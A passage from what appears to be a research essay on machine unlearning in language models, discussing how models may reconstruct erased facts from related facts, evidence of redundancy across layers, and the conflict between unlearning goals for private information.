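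Recovering a fact would then not show that it had survived unlearning. If the model learned again that Oslo is north of Berlin and Berlin is north of Rome, it could state that Oslo is north of Rome even if unlearning had erased all three latitudes. Guo and colleagues ran into a simple version of this problem when they made models unlearn every athlete in one sport. They did not count this as a valid test, because a model that relearns that half of these athletes play basketball can reasonably guess that the others do too. Random codes and the names of invented authors are better test material because nothing else in the data implies them.

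Rupa and Andy observed a different kind of reconstruction. When they removed the direction their probe uses from one layer of a 70-million-parameter model, the signal there fell by three quarters, but later layers partly restored it. Those layers must have used other information about the same text. This shows redundancy within a single pass through the model, not that the model derived one fact from neighbouring facts.

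Geometric storage would also create a conflict between two common goals of unlearning: making a model behave as if it had never been trained on the chosen data, and making it stop generating the fact. A model never trained on the statement that Oslo is north of Rome would still generate it if it had learned where both cities are. When private information follows from other facts, meeting the first goal would therefore not be enough to keep it private. Developers would also have to remove some of those other facts or settle for suppression.
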